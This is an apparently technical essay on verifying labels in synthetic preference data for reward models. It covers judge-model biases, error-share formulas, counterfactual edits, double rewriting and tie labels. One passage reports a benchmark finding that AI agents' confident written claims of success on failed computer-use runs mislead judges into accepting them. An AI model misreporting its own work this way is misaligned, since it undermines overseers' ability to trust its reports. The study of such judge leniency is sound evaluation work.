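Chang and colleagues use the majority vote of each panel as their reference, whose reliability can be roughly estimated. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, two of them will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, which matches the observed figure. The majority of three will then be right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of pairs, so even a dataset with perfect labels would match the majority only about 90% of the time. The true ceiling may be higher or lower, because annotators tend to find the same pairs difficult, but a figure such as "85% agreement with people" means little without an estimate of that ceiling.

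More careful labelling is possible but takes a lot of time. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on a computer or phone. Three people independently decided whether each run had succeeded, and two senior reviewers discussed the cases where the three disagreed. This took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run, including a second review of the hardest cases. Most text pairs would take far less time than these runs, some of which had a hundred steps, but even at one minute each, 600,000 pairs would take 10,000 hours.

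A builder can afford human review only for a random sample, to estimate the error rate of the rest, and perhaps for pairs on which automated checks disagree. The reviewers need to know the subject. Someone who doesn't know the safe dose of a drug can't tell which of two confident answers about it is wrong.

### Judges on easy and hard pairs

Builders use judge models for most label checks because a judge model can compare any two texts. A pass means only that one model, given one prompt, picked the response labeled as better.

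The way the builder asks the question affects how reliable this check is. Chang and colleagues don't tell their judges which response is labeled as better. The judge picks one, and a program compares the choice with the label. NVIDIA ran each comparison with the responses in both orders and kept only pairs with consistent verdicts. If a builder requires both verdicts to match an existing label, a judge that always picks the first response will never pass a pair, but one that guesses at random will still pass a quarter of them, whether their labels are right or wrong.

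Hiding the label matters because judges asked to approve something tend to be lenient. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models on their human-labelled runs. Each judge read the record of a run, with the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of runs. On a subset of 284 hard cases, the best result was 69.7% and the average was 52%. About 70% of these hard runs were failures, so a program that always answered "fail" would have been as accurate as the best judge. (Claude Opus 4.8 did recognise about 70% of the successes as well, all of which the program would have missed.)

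Across all judges and runs, mistaken acceptances outnumbered mistaken rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Sun and colleagues trace this leniency to the agent's written account of its actions. Removing that text changed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas altering which screenshots the judge received changed only 5% to 7%. A judge can therefore easily mistake a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success for a successful one.

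These accuracy figures are for long records of computer use, so they don't apply to pairs of text responses. The leniency is more likely to carry over, at least to a judge that passes or fails an edit. If an upgraded response begins "To be precise" and then gives the wrong figure, a judge asked whether accuracy has improved may well say yes. A judge that chooses between two unlabelled responses has no lenient option, but the confident wording can still influence its choice.

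Chang and colleagues provide evidence on text from more recent models. They had 25 models score the conversations in their final 1,000 pairs, one conversation at a time, and counted a model as right if it gave the higher score to the conversation labeled better. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had the highest accuracy at 85.1%, and the average was 70.1%. Accuracy varied widely by criterion. Claude Opus 5 was right on 96% of the friendliness pairs and 73% of the clarity pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 97% and 64%.

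The models also did worse when the two conversations were closer in quality. On average, they were right 73.6% of the time when one conversation was meant to be good and the other bad, but only 63.4% when one was meant to be good and the other acceptable. Many of the errors were ties, which counted as wrong. The weakest model, Qwen3-4B, gave both conversations the same score in 57% of pairs. Direct comparison avoids such ties, but a judge that detects no difference may then be choosing at random.

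The labels in this test also limit the scores. They match human majority votes on about 85% of pairs, so a judge that always agreed with the majority would score only about 85%. A score of 85.1% may therefore be close to the highest meaningful score.

### Features that change a judge's verdict

Some of a judge's errors come from missing knowledge, such as how long an egg takes to boil, and others come from a bias toward features unrelated to quality. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that measures twelve such biases. They started from pairs that people had labelled. To test for a bias toward attractive formatting, for example, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash add formatting to the worse response and remove it from the better one, without changing the content. To test for position bias, they moved the worse response to first place.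 They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

The table gives results, in percentages, for four of the eleven judges and two of the seven reward models. The last four columns give the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Model | Accuracy before the change | Length | Formatting | Position | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
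| o4-mini | 83.8 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 83.0 | 15.5 | 20.4 | n/a | 11.4 |
| RewardBench 2 reward model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 83.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 | n/a | 23.3 |

Length, position and formatting were the most persistent problems across the models. Invented citations misled several small judges but had little effect on the stronger ones. Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted robustness poorly. The two reward models in the table are almost equally accurate, but one is twice as easy to mislead as the other. A builder who selects a judge on accuracy alone could therefore choose one that is easier to mislead.

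The share of correct verdicts lost makes the better judges look more biased than they are, because rewriting a pair also turns some wrong verdicts into correct ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 correct verdicts became wrong but 291 wrong ones became correct, so accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong ones became correct, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

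The other feature works in the opposite direction. Rewriting might accidentally make the worse response better, so Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare most of the rewritten pairs and dropped those where its choice no longer matched the human label. Some of the dropped pairs may have been labelled correctly, with Gemini misjudging them because of the feature added in rewriting. The length test lost 209 of its 500 pairs, more than any other test. If judges share a preference for length, the benchmark probably understates it. All the judges tested date from 2025 or earlier, though Mikhailov and colleagues also found a preference for longer responses when they asked slightly newer judges about naturalness.

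For someone building a reward model, the direction of these errors matters as much as their number. Suppose 100 pairs in a set of 1,000 have wrong labels, and the chosen response is longer in 50 of them and shorter in the other 50. A judge biased towards longer responses might catch 25 of the first group and 45 of the second. That is 70% of the errors, but 25 of the 30 that remain favour the longer response, whereas the errors were evenly split before the check.

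### Checking labels with an existing reward model

A reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect the result. NVIDIA labelled its early preference data with a judge, then switched to a reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples because it did better on RewardBench, a public set of pairs with known labels. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, where the two responses are difficult to tell apart, the judge was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the reward model was right 87% of the time.

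NVIDIA doesn't name the judge that scored 54%. Elsewhere in the report, three GPT-4 models score between 70% and 75% on these hard pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 81%. The reward model's advantage over a good judge of the time was therefore much smaller than 33 points. It also did worse than the GPT-4 models on a group of older test sets, scoring 67% against their 71% to 74%. NVIDIA suggests this was because the reward model wasn't trained on the training data from those sets. All these models are now old, but the uneven results are a reason for builders to test a reward model on their own kind of prompt before relying on it.

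What a pass verifies is that the label fits the preferences the reward model has already learned. This makes the check unsuitable for data intended to correct those preferences. If the existing model overrates length, it will approve pairs in which the chosen response is merely longer, and it will reject some of the pairs that could have taught a new model to do better. Crome's edited pairs have exactly this corrective purpose. (Crome uses its existing reward model differently, to select pairs by confidence, which a later section discusses.)

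### How many wrong labels remain

A judge's accuracy doesn't by itself give the share of wrong labels in the filtered dataset. That share depends on three quantities:

- e, the share of pairs with wrong labels before the check
- c, the share of those wrong pairs that the judge catches
- f, the share of correctly labelled pairs that it rejects by mistake

The wrong pairs that survive make up e(1 − c) of the original data, and the correct ones make up (1 − e)(1 − f). The error share after the check is therefore

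e′ = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10% of 1,000 pairs have wrong labels, and the judge removes 70% of those but also wrongly removes 10% of the correctly labeled pairs. That leaves 30 wrong pairs and 810 correct ones. The share of wrong labels falls from 10% to 3.6% (30 of 840), and 16% of the data is lost.

In terms of odds, the check multiplies the ratio of wrong to right labels by (1 − c)/(1 − f), here 0.3/0.9, or one third. If c and f are equal, the ratio stays the same and filtering only shrinks the dataset. If f is larger than c, filtering raises the share of wrong labels. Builders can estimate c by planting known errors in the data, as the section on auditing describes.

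The benefit of adding a second judge depends on how many of the 30 surviving errors it catches. In the table, adding one always discards a further 10% of the good pairs.

| Second judge | Pairs left | Wrong labels left | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | 30 | 3.6% |
| Catches 70% of the surviving errors | 738 | 9 | 1.2% |
| Catches 20% of them | 753 | 24 | 3.2% |
| Catches none of them | 759 | 30 | 4.0% |

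The 70% row shows the expected result if the two judges make their mistakes independently. In the bottom row, the second judge misses every wrong pair that the first one missed. It could still be as accurate as the first when tested alone, catching 70 of the 100 wrong pairs. But here it removes only good pairs, so the error share rises from 3.6% to 4.0%. If the only good pairs it rejected were ones the first judge had already rejected, the error share would stay at 3.6%.

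### Agreement between models that make the same mistakes

Agreement between models can be a weak check when the models are nearly identical, as an early example shows. In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) generated new questions from Wikipedia passages, each with an answer that was supposed to be in the passage. In a sample of 100 questions, 96% were fluent, but the answers were less reliable. One question asks who played the mother in the television series *Mister Peepers*, and the attached answer is Ann Sheridan, although the passage names Ruth McDevitt.

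To remove such errors, Paranjape and colleagues had six copies of one model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, answer each question. They kept the question only if at least five copies agreed on the answer. In 300 examples annotated by hand, the error share was 29.8% before filtering and 25.3% after, a difference that sampling variation could largely explain.

The filter discarded only about 5% of the data. Even if every discarded example was wrong, it caught at most about 5 of every 30 errors. The problem was that it missed most of the errors, though it probably discarded few good examples. When a badly formed question misled one copy, it usually misled the others too.

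Judges from different companies are less alike, but their errors still overlap. Among the best judges that Sun and colleagues tested, Cohen's kappa between pairs was about 0.71, and they tended to fail on the same difficult runs. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, even though at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs. Asking the same judge again is no substitute for using different judges, because it only reveals that judge's random variation. With some randomness in the sampling, asking again changed 6% to 9% of the verdicts.

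Chang and colleagues report how label accuracy changed when each of two judges filtered the 150 annotated pairs. Each judge kept only the pairs where its preference matched the label.

| Stage | Pairs left | Yield | Labels matching the human majority | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 100% | 73.3% | 66–80% |
| After the first judge | 114 | 76% | 84.2% | 76–90% |
| After both judges | 104 | 69% | 84.6% | 76–90% |

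Most of the improvement came from the first judge. The counts imply that it rejected 22 of the 40 pairs whose labels disagreed with the majority and 14 of the 110 whose labels agreed, so in the formula c is 55% and f is 13%. The second judge removed only 2 of the 18 remaining mismatches and lost 8 of the 96 matches, so c was 11% and f was 8%. If it had worked as well as the first judge on the pairs it received, the share of mismatches would have fallen to about 9%, but it stayed at 15%.

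Shared errors are one possible reason. The other is that some of the 18 mismatched labels may have been correct. If the human majority is wrong on one pair in ten, as estimated above, about 11 of the 114 labels would differ from it even if all 114 were correct, and a good judge should accept those labels. The annotations aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

An automatic test of the outcome suggests that some of the remaining errors were real. The benchmark that supplied the tasks can check, without a model or annotator, whether the agent completed them. In the final dataset, 329 pairs were labeled on how well the agent resolved the customer's problem. The two conversations received the same outcome score in 271 of these pairs. In the other 58, the score contradicted the label 9 times (16%).

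The final dataset may also have a higher error rate than the 150 annotated pairs. When the judges rejected a pair, Chang and colleagues generated a new one for the same task, up to twice. These retries produced 230 of the final 1,000 pairs, but all the annotated pairs came from first attempts. The judges accepted 68% of first attempts, 45% of second attempts and 36% of third attempts, so the tasks that needed retries were probably harder to label correctly. If e is higher and the judges are the same, the formula gives a higher e′. A builder who retries rejected pairs should have people check a separate sample from the later attempts.

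### When the judge is related to the generator

A judge is likely to share the most errors with the generator when they are the same model or closely related, because both may have learned the same falsehoods. Suppose the generator has learned the wrong date for a treaty and "corrects" an answer that had the right one. A judge trained on similar data may have learned the same wrong date and rate the edited answer as more accurate. Changing the prompt or the order of the responses will not reveal this error, and a second related judge may well repeat it. A check against a reference work or by a judge from another model family is more likely to catch it.

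A related judge may also prefer text that sounds like its own, as Mikhailov and colleagues found for ratings of naturalness. When this preference contaminates a dataset or evaluation, researchers call it "preference leakage". Its effect on a label check depends on which model wrote each response. In Chang and colleagues' data, both filter judges had also generated some of the conversations, but the two conversations in each pair always came from the same model. A preference for that model's style would therefore not favour either side, although errors the judge shares with that model could still affect the verdict.

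Counterfactual edits don't have this protection, because the edited response comes from the rewriting model and the original often comes from another. A judge biased towards the rewriting model's style will tend to favour the edited text in every pair. It will therefore accept some upgrades that improved nothing and reject some degradation pairs with correct labels.

A builder can check for bias in the judge by recording its rejection rate separately for upgrades and degradations. A higher rate for degradations could reflect such bias, but it could also mean that the rewriting model is bad at making answers worse. Running an unrelated judge on a sample of the same pairs helps distinguish these causes. If the gap between the rates largely disappears, the first judge's bias is the more likely cause.

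## Checking that an edit changed only what it was meant to change

Even when the label is correct, a reward model can learn from the wrong difference between two responses. If an edit that introduces a factual error also makes the answer shorter and plainer, the model may learn to reward length or style instead of accuracy.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how often style correlates with the label in a collection of preference pairs used to train many open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained a list, that response was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. All of those labels may be right, since a list is often easier to use. But a reward model trained on them can learn to favour lists even where they add nothing.

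Counterfactual edits should break this link, and the isolation check tests whether they do.

### Crome's verification prompt

Srivastava and colleagues use a judge for the isolation check. The judge receives the user's question, the original response, the edited response, the name of the target quality and the five elements that raise or lower it. For a degradation, the judge identifies which elements changed, then checks whether the target quality is noticeably weaker and whether everything else is unaffected. It returns "Pass" if both are true and "Fail" otherwise. The prompt for upgrades is the same except that the quality has to be noticeably stronger.

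The two conditions are hard to meet together because a large change to one quality is more likely to disturb the others, while a small change may not count as noticeable. A single verdict covers both conditions, so a builder who sees many failures can't tell whether the rewriting model is changing too little or too much.

The judge is also told which response is the edit and what the edit was supposed to do, which encourages the leniency described in the previous section. It has to confirm that the other four qualities are unaffected, but it receives the list of elements only for the target quality and has to infer the elements of the others.

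### One example, line by line

Srivastava and colleagues give one complete example. A user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The chosen response has a table with rows for greenhouse gas emissions and land use changes, explains how each causes warming, and adds that there are many other causes. The rejected response has the same two rows but omits most of the explanation and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. The five qualities are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

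All five degradations passed, as did every upgrade except the one for conciseness. The table compares all the edits with their originals except the completeness degradation and the clarity upgrade, so it covers eight of the ten. The word counts exclude table markup.

| Edit | Verdict | Words in chosen response | Words in rejected response | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy degradation | Pass | 135 | 123 | The terms "water cycling" and "energy balance" are gone |
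| Clarity degradation | Pass | 135 | 100 | Explanations and an example are gone |
| Format degradation | Pass | 135 | 132 | The opening line still promises a table |
| Conciseness degradation | Pass | 135 | 218 | New factual claims, one of them contradicting the text |
| Accuracy upgrade | Pass | 96 | 64 | The reference to the missing table is gone |
| Completeness upgrade | Pass | 107 | 64 | The reference to the missing table is gone |
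| Format upgrade | Pass | 69 | 64 | Little else |
| Conciseness upgrade | Fail | 55 | 64 | The column headings are gone |

The accuracy degradation mostly works as intended. It replaces the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with the fluent but false claim that they "make the sky brighter". It also describes global warming as a simple issue with one major cause. The structure and tone stay the same, and the text is only 9% shorter.

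The clarity degradation is less well isolated. It deletes the sentence about trapped heat, the words that link land use to warming, and the example about forests. The remaining text is no harder to read but explains less, so completeness has fallen at least as much as clarity. The judge had a reason to pass the edit, because the list of elements for clarity includes stating how each cause leads to warming, but the lists for accuracy and completeness include nearly the same thing. The instructions called for mutually exclusive qualities, but these overlap so much that deleting the explanation lowers more than one of them.

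The upgrades overlap too, since those for accuracy and completeness both add a sentence beginning "These gases trap heat in the atmosphere". The reward model is trained only on the texts, without the names of the qualities, so both upgrades train it on much the same change. A builder can check for this overlap before generating any edits by having a judge or a person read all 25 elements for a prompt together.

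The edit meant to make the answer less concise pads it with phrases such as "as I mentioned earlier". But it also adds that greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation, which is correct and arguably improves the answer. On land use, it keeps the original statement that cleared land reflects less sunlight, then contradicts it by adding that when trees are gone "that sunlight is reflected back, causing warming". The edit passed even though it changed accuracy as well as conciseness.

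The original statement is itself wrong. Forests are generally darker than the crops or grassland that replace them, so clearing a forest usually makes the land reflect more sunlight, which on its own has a cooling effect. Deforestation still contributes to global warming, mainly because it releases carbon dioxide. In the tropics, it also reduces cooling from evaporation.

An isolation check compares an edit only with its original, so it can't detect a factual error that was already there. In this example, the clarity degradation deletes the original's false claim, so that pair trains the reward model to score the response containing the claim higher. The accuracy degradation replaces the false claim with the statement that cleared land "becomes smoother, which leads to more warming". This supposed error is arguably closer to the truth, because smoother land does lose heat to the air less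 easily. To prevent such problems, a builder has to check the facts in the original before asking for edits.

The chosen response also has more words than the rejected one in six of the seven passing pairs in the table. The only edit that failed would have produced a pair with a shorter chosen response. The judge was probably right to fail it, because the edit had lost its column headings and was hardly more concise. But dropping that pair adds to the imbalance toward longer chosen responses. One example can't show how common this is in Crome, but a builder can check another dataset by comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses before and after the check.

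A stricter version of the check would not tell the judge which quality the edit was meant to change. The judge would receive the two responses in random order, with the elements for all five qualities, and say for each quality which response is better or whether they are equal. A program would then pass the pair only if the responses differed in the intended direction on the target quality and were equal on the other four. This takes a longer prompt, or five short ones, but it records which quality changed when an edit fails.

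### Rewriting twice

Better instructions can't fully solve the problem, because rewriting models make some changes whatever the instructions say. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured what existing reward models respond to. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to change only one attribute, such as sentiment or length. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well, and it tended to answer any response phrased as a question. One response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When told to make it more positive, GPT-4o returned a cheerful description of the company TaskRabbit.

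If a builder compares such a rewrite with its original, the effects of the typos or the new information get mixed up with the effect of sentiment. One remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o will have corrected the spelling in both, so spelling no longer affects the comparison.

To test this, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They took film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and estimated how much beginning with a vowel affects a reward model's score. That effect should be close to zero. One of the reviews with typos began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the reward model scored it at −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and fixed the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite began with "It" again and also scored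 −5.6.

- With one rewrite, the estimated effect of the vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0.
- With two rewrites, it is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Across all the reviews, the estimate from one rewrite became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

The second rewrite made less difference in two other tests. One measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be roughly zero. Both methods gave estimates close to zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted as length became more correlated with sentiment in the data. The other test measured the effect of helpfulness. Both estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate was slightly steadier. The benefit of a second rewrite therefore depends on how strongly the rewriting model's accidental changes affect the score.

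Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the target attribute's effect without interacting with it. Spelling corrections fit the first assumption well. Changes in length often don't, because edits for clarity tend to lengthen the text in one direction and shorten it in the other, and rewriting twice doesn't remove that difference.

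The TaskRabbit response shows a partial success. A reward model scored the original at 0.077, the positive rewrite at 0.108 and the second, less positive rewrite at 0.094. Comparing the positive rewrite with the original gives an apparent sentiment effect of 0.031. Comparing it with the second rewrite reduces that effect to 0.014, because both rewrites explain what TaskRabbit is.

RATE measures averages, but a dataset builder could also use its double rewriting to make training pairs. The rewriting model would degrade a response, then restore the degraded copy. The restored copy would be the chosen response and the degraded copy the rejected one. Both would carry the rewriting model's typical phrasing, which would balance it within each pair. Crome's mix of upgrades and degradations balances it only across the dataset. The extra cost is modest, since Reber and colleagues paid about 60 US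 dollars for both rewrites of 25,000 reviews.

Restoration can fail. To repair an egg answer that gives three minutes, the rewriting model has to supply the right time, and it may write seven instead. The restored pair therefore needs its own label check. Because the side effects cancel only on average, this method also can't show that any particular pair differs only in the intended way.

Bharadwaj and colleagues later used pairs made this way to test four reward models for five biases: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They wrote or collected 100 questions per bias, and three people compared the two rewrites for each question. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, but on only about 15% of the list structure pairs.

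This study relies on RATE's method and doesn't test how well the method isolates each feature. In the example for length, the short answer says that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A reward model that prefers the long version could be responding to its length, the extra information or the technical vocabulary.

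### What Crome's theorem assumes

Srivastava and colleagues support their method with a theorem about learning from edited pairs. The theorem treats each feature of a response as either on or off. Of these features, k are causal, meaning they determine the true reward, and another ℓ are spurious. An ideal edit flips one causal feature and leaves all the other causal and spurious features unchanged.

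The last condition does most of the work. A reward model learns from differences between two responses, and a feature that is the same in both contributes nothing to the difference. For a simple case with one causal feature C and one spurious feature S, the difference in score between the two responses is

Δ = a × (change in C) + b × (change in S)

where a and b are the weights that the reward model has to learn. If S never changes, the pairs reveal a and say nothing in favour of a non-zero b. The method in the theorem, which picks the smallest weights that fit the data, will then set b to zero.

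Now suppose that C is clarity and S is length, and that every edit for clarity also changes length by an equal amount in the same direction. We can then learn only the sum a + b from the pairs. If the true weights are a = 2 and b = 0, then a = 1 and b = 1 fit the data just as well. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does choosing the weights with the smallest total size, which is 2 in both cases.

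For ideal edits, the theorem bounds the error in the learned weights by

constant × (total size of the smaller true weights) × [4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m)]

where m is the number of edited pairs. The number of spurious features appears only inside a logarithm. With k = 5, an increase from 1,000 spurious features to a million multiplies the square root by only 1.4. This is the main attraction of the result, because nobody can list all the spurious features of a text.

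For a small number of qualities, however, the bound is too loose to be useful. The term 4/k doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, and it equals 0.8 for the five qualities Crome names for each prompt. The constant in the proof is about 5.7, and with so few qualities, none of the true weights count as large enough to leave out of the second factor. The bound is then more than four times the total size of the true weights, so a model that set every weight to zero would satisfy it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that because their assumptions are idealised, the guarantees are indicative and not exact predictions.

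The more serious problem is that real edits break the theorem's central condition, which is that no spurious features change along with the target. According to another appendix to the same paper, some do change and are very hard to separate from the target.

### How far unrelated questions help

To handle features that change during an edit, Srivastava and colleagues use the tie-labelled pairs described earlier, in which both responses are paired with an unrelated question. Training on these pairs penalizes a reward model that adds a fixed bonus for length, which pushes it toward dropping the bonus.

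The reward model takes the question as input along with the answer, so it could learn to reward length only when the answer is relevant. That would satisfy the tie labels but keep the bias in the cases that matter, because in practice N candidate answers to the same question are nearly always all relevant. Srivastava and colleagues describe almost exactly this outcome as the aim, writing that bullet points "should be rewarded only if the content of the answer is relevant". This is better than rewarding bullet points everywhere, but a relevant answer can still score higher for formatting it didn't need.

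Testing is needed to find out whether a reward model learns to ignore length altogether or only when answers are paired with unrelated questions. Srivastava and colleagues compared edits alone with edits plus several kinds of tie. Every kind of tie improved average accuracy, and the unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. Ties made by rewriting gave the best result on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's choices survive changes such as paraphrasing and added punctuation. The unrelated questions therefore help, but they don't remove every sensitivity to surface features. Neither benchmark shows whether length still raises the scores of relevant answers. A builder can test this by padding some good answers without adding information and scoring them with their own questions.

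### Ties made by rewriting

Ties made by rewriting keep the original question, so they can teach the reward model to ignore a feature in relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues tried the two kinds mentioned earlier.

A paraphrase should vary the style and keep the content fixed, but the printed prompt includes the instruction to paraphrase the text "while maintaining the style". A model that follows this instruction will change only the wording, so the reward model won't learn to ignore differences in tone or formatting. The results for this kind of tie may therefore reflect the prompt more than paraphrasing in general.

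The other kind starts from an ordinary preference pair. Given one prompt, a model describes how the two responses differ on each quality. Given another, it rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one. The rewrite should keep the rejected response's style, so that the finished pair differs mainly in style. Srivastava and colleagues found that the content didn't match perfectly. As with other edits, some spurious features changed with the content, and the tie can't teach the reward model to ignore a difference that the rewrite has removed.

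In both cases, a mistake produces a false tie, in which one response is better but the two are labeled as equal. If a paraphrase changes "take two tablets a day" to "take two tablets an hour", the tie label trains the reward model to ignore the difference.

The cost can be calculated. Suppose that one response is better in a particular way, and that people prefer it 80% of the time. With ordinary labels, the reward model fits the data best when σ(Δ) = 0.8, which gives a score gap of Δ = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The tie loss has the same form as the ordinary loss with a target of 0.5. If half of these pairs are wrongly labelled as ties, the best fit is the average of the two targets:

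σ(Δ) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, so Δ = log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62

The gap between the two responses' scores has fallen by more than half, from 1.39 to 0.62. The better response still scores higher if nothing else differs. But if the reward model also adds one point for the longer response, a short correct answer will now lose to a long incorrect one that it would have beaten before.

False ties do more damage when the difference in quality is clear-cut:

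| Share of such pairs wrongly labelled as ties | Score gap if people prefer the better response 80% of the time | Score gap if they prefer it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 2.77 |
| 25% | 0.97 | 1.88 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 1.07 |

A wrong dose belongs in the last column. If only one in ten of the pairs that differ in this way is a false tie, the gap falls by 40%.

### Similarity scores and layered checks

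Many builders check a paraphrase by measuring the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's. A low score can reveal that the paraphrase has changed the subject. The check is much less suited to detecting a changed detail. For example, "take this with food" and "do not take this with food" give opposite instructions, but their embeddings can be very similar because they share a subject and nearly all their words.

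Long responses make the problem worse. As a rough illustration, suppose a response has 20 sentences and its vector is the average of their vectors, which are equal in length and at right angles to one another. If a paraphrase replaces one sentence with something unrelated, the cosine similarity is still 19/20, or 0.95. Adding "not" to a sentence would change its vector less, so the score would be even higher. Real embedding models don't simply average sentences, but they also have to fit a whole response into one vector.

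*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) combines a similarity score with several other checks. It is a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt to what different users want. Each of its 1,097 tasks has four responses that should agree in substance but differ in style, and each response has a prompt that it fits best. The styles vary on five scales, such as formality and conciseness, with five levels each. Every prompt also has two paraphrases, so a reward model can be tested on different wordings of the same request.

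The checks cover different parts of this material:

| Check | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges score each set of responses from 1 to 10 on quality, variety of style and agreement in substance, with a third judge for disputes | Whether the average quality and the other two scores reach 7 | A factual difference that the judges consider minor |
| The same judges score the prompts | Whether each prompt suits its response | A preference that the judges share but users don't |
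| Cosine similarity of at least 0.70 | Whether a paraphrased prompt stays close to the original | A negation or a changed number |
| Matching of final answers in maths | Whether the answers are equivalent | Errors in the reasoning |
| Unit tests for code | Whether the program runs correctly on the test inputs | Errors on other inputs |
| A search for standard refusal phrases in the safety tasks | Whether a response declined to answer | Refusals in unusual wording |
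| Human inspection of a random 20% | Anything the reader notices | Errors in the other 80% |

In RMGAP, Zhou and Li also use the same embedding model and similarity threshold of 0.70 to remove near-duplicates from the 3,563 prompts they had collected, which gives some idea of how strict the threshold is. This removed only 192 prompts. Prompts on different subjects therefore seldom score that high, and a paraphrase that does is very probably about the same subject, though this is far from showing that it makes the same request.

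Crome's isolation check gives one overall verdict, whereas RMGAP tests for each kind of error separately. The maths and code tests are the most valuable addition, because they don't depend on a model's judgement. But for ordinary prose, RMGAP relies on judges' scores to check agreement in substance, and a score of 7 out of 10 still allows real differences.

One of Zhou and Li's complete examples explains what "armed robbery" means. The formal response identifies the crime by the presence of "a firearm or other deadly weapon", while the casual response says even a toy gun counts if the robber uses it to intimidate someone. The law varies from place to place, but the two responses give different answers to a question a reader might well have. This may do little harm in a benchmark about style, because the prompts make clear which style the user wants. But if a builder labelled the two responses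 a tie, the reward model would learn to ignore the difference in substance as well as in tone.

The styles also aren't isolated from one another. Although conciseness has its own scale, responses at the most rigorous level of structure average 909 tokens, and those at the most fragmented level average 684. Part of this difference may come from how Zhou and Li combined the levels, but a reward model trained on these responses could still fail to separate good structure from length.

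For prose pairs labelled as ties, a simple program can catch some differences that similarity scores miss. It extracts every number, unit, date, name and negation from both responses and flags any pair in which the lists differ. Some flags will be false alarms, for example when one response says "half an hour" and the other says "30 minutes". A judge can then decide just whether the flagged passages mean the same thing, which is easier than deciding whether two whole responses are equally good.

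## How filtering changes which pairs remain

Fluency scores, label checks and isolation checks are all used to decide whether to keep or drop a pair. Builders usually judge these checks by the errors they remove, but dropping pairs also changes the make-up of the data and can bias a dataset even when every label is correct. Crome's confidence filter can also raise the share of wrong labels, because it selects pairs by how much the reward model might learn from them, not by whether their labels are correct.

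### The confidence filter and the case for it

The rule comes from Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, short for robust reward model. They started with 700,000 preference pairs and combined each prompt's own two responses with four that models had written for two other prompts. Six responses make 15 possible pairs, 14 of them new. In eight of the new pairs, only one response answers the prompt, and Liu and colleagues labelled it as chosen. In the other six, neither response answers the prompt, and they labelled the pair a tie.

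They expected most of these pairs to be too easy, so they trained a baseline reward model on the original data and used it to score a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the baseline's probability that the first response was better differed from the label by at least 0.2. The label was 1 if the first response was better, 0 if the second was, and 0.5 for a tie. The kept pairs and the original data totaled 2.4 million training examples, which implies that about 35% of the scored pairs passed the filter.

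Srivastava and colleagues apply the same rule to Crome's synthetic pairs, also with a threshold of 0.2. Its effect depends on the type of pair:

- A preference pair stays only if the baseline gives the chosen response a probability below 0.8. For a reward model that scores responses separately, this means the chosen response leads by less than 1.39 points, or trails.
- A tie stays only if the baseline is more than 0.2 from even, so that one response has a probability above 0.7. The scores then differ by more than 0.85.

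If the baseline gives the correct egg answer a probability of 0.95, the pair goes. At 0.6 or 0.1 it stays.

The filter is meant to focus training on distinctions the model hasn't yet learned. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently produce tiny updates, as the first section showed, so training on them uses computing time but improves the model little. The original pairs aren't filtered, so a new reward model can still learn simple distinctions from them.

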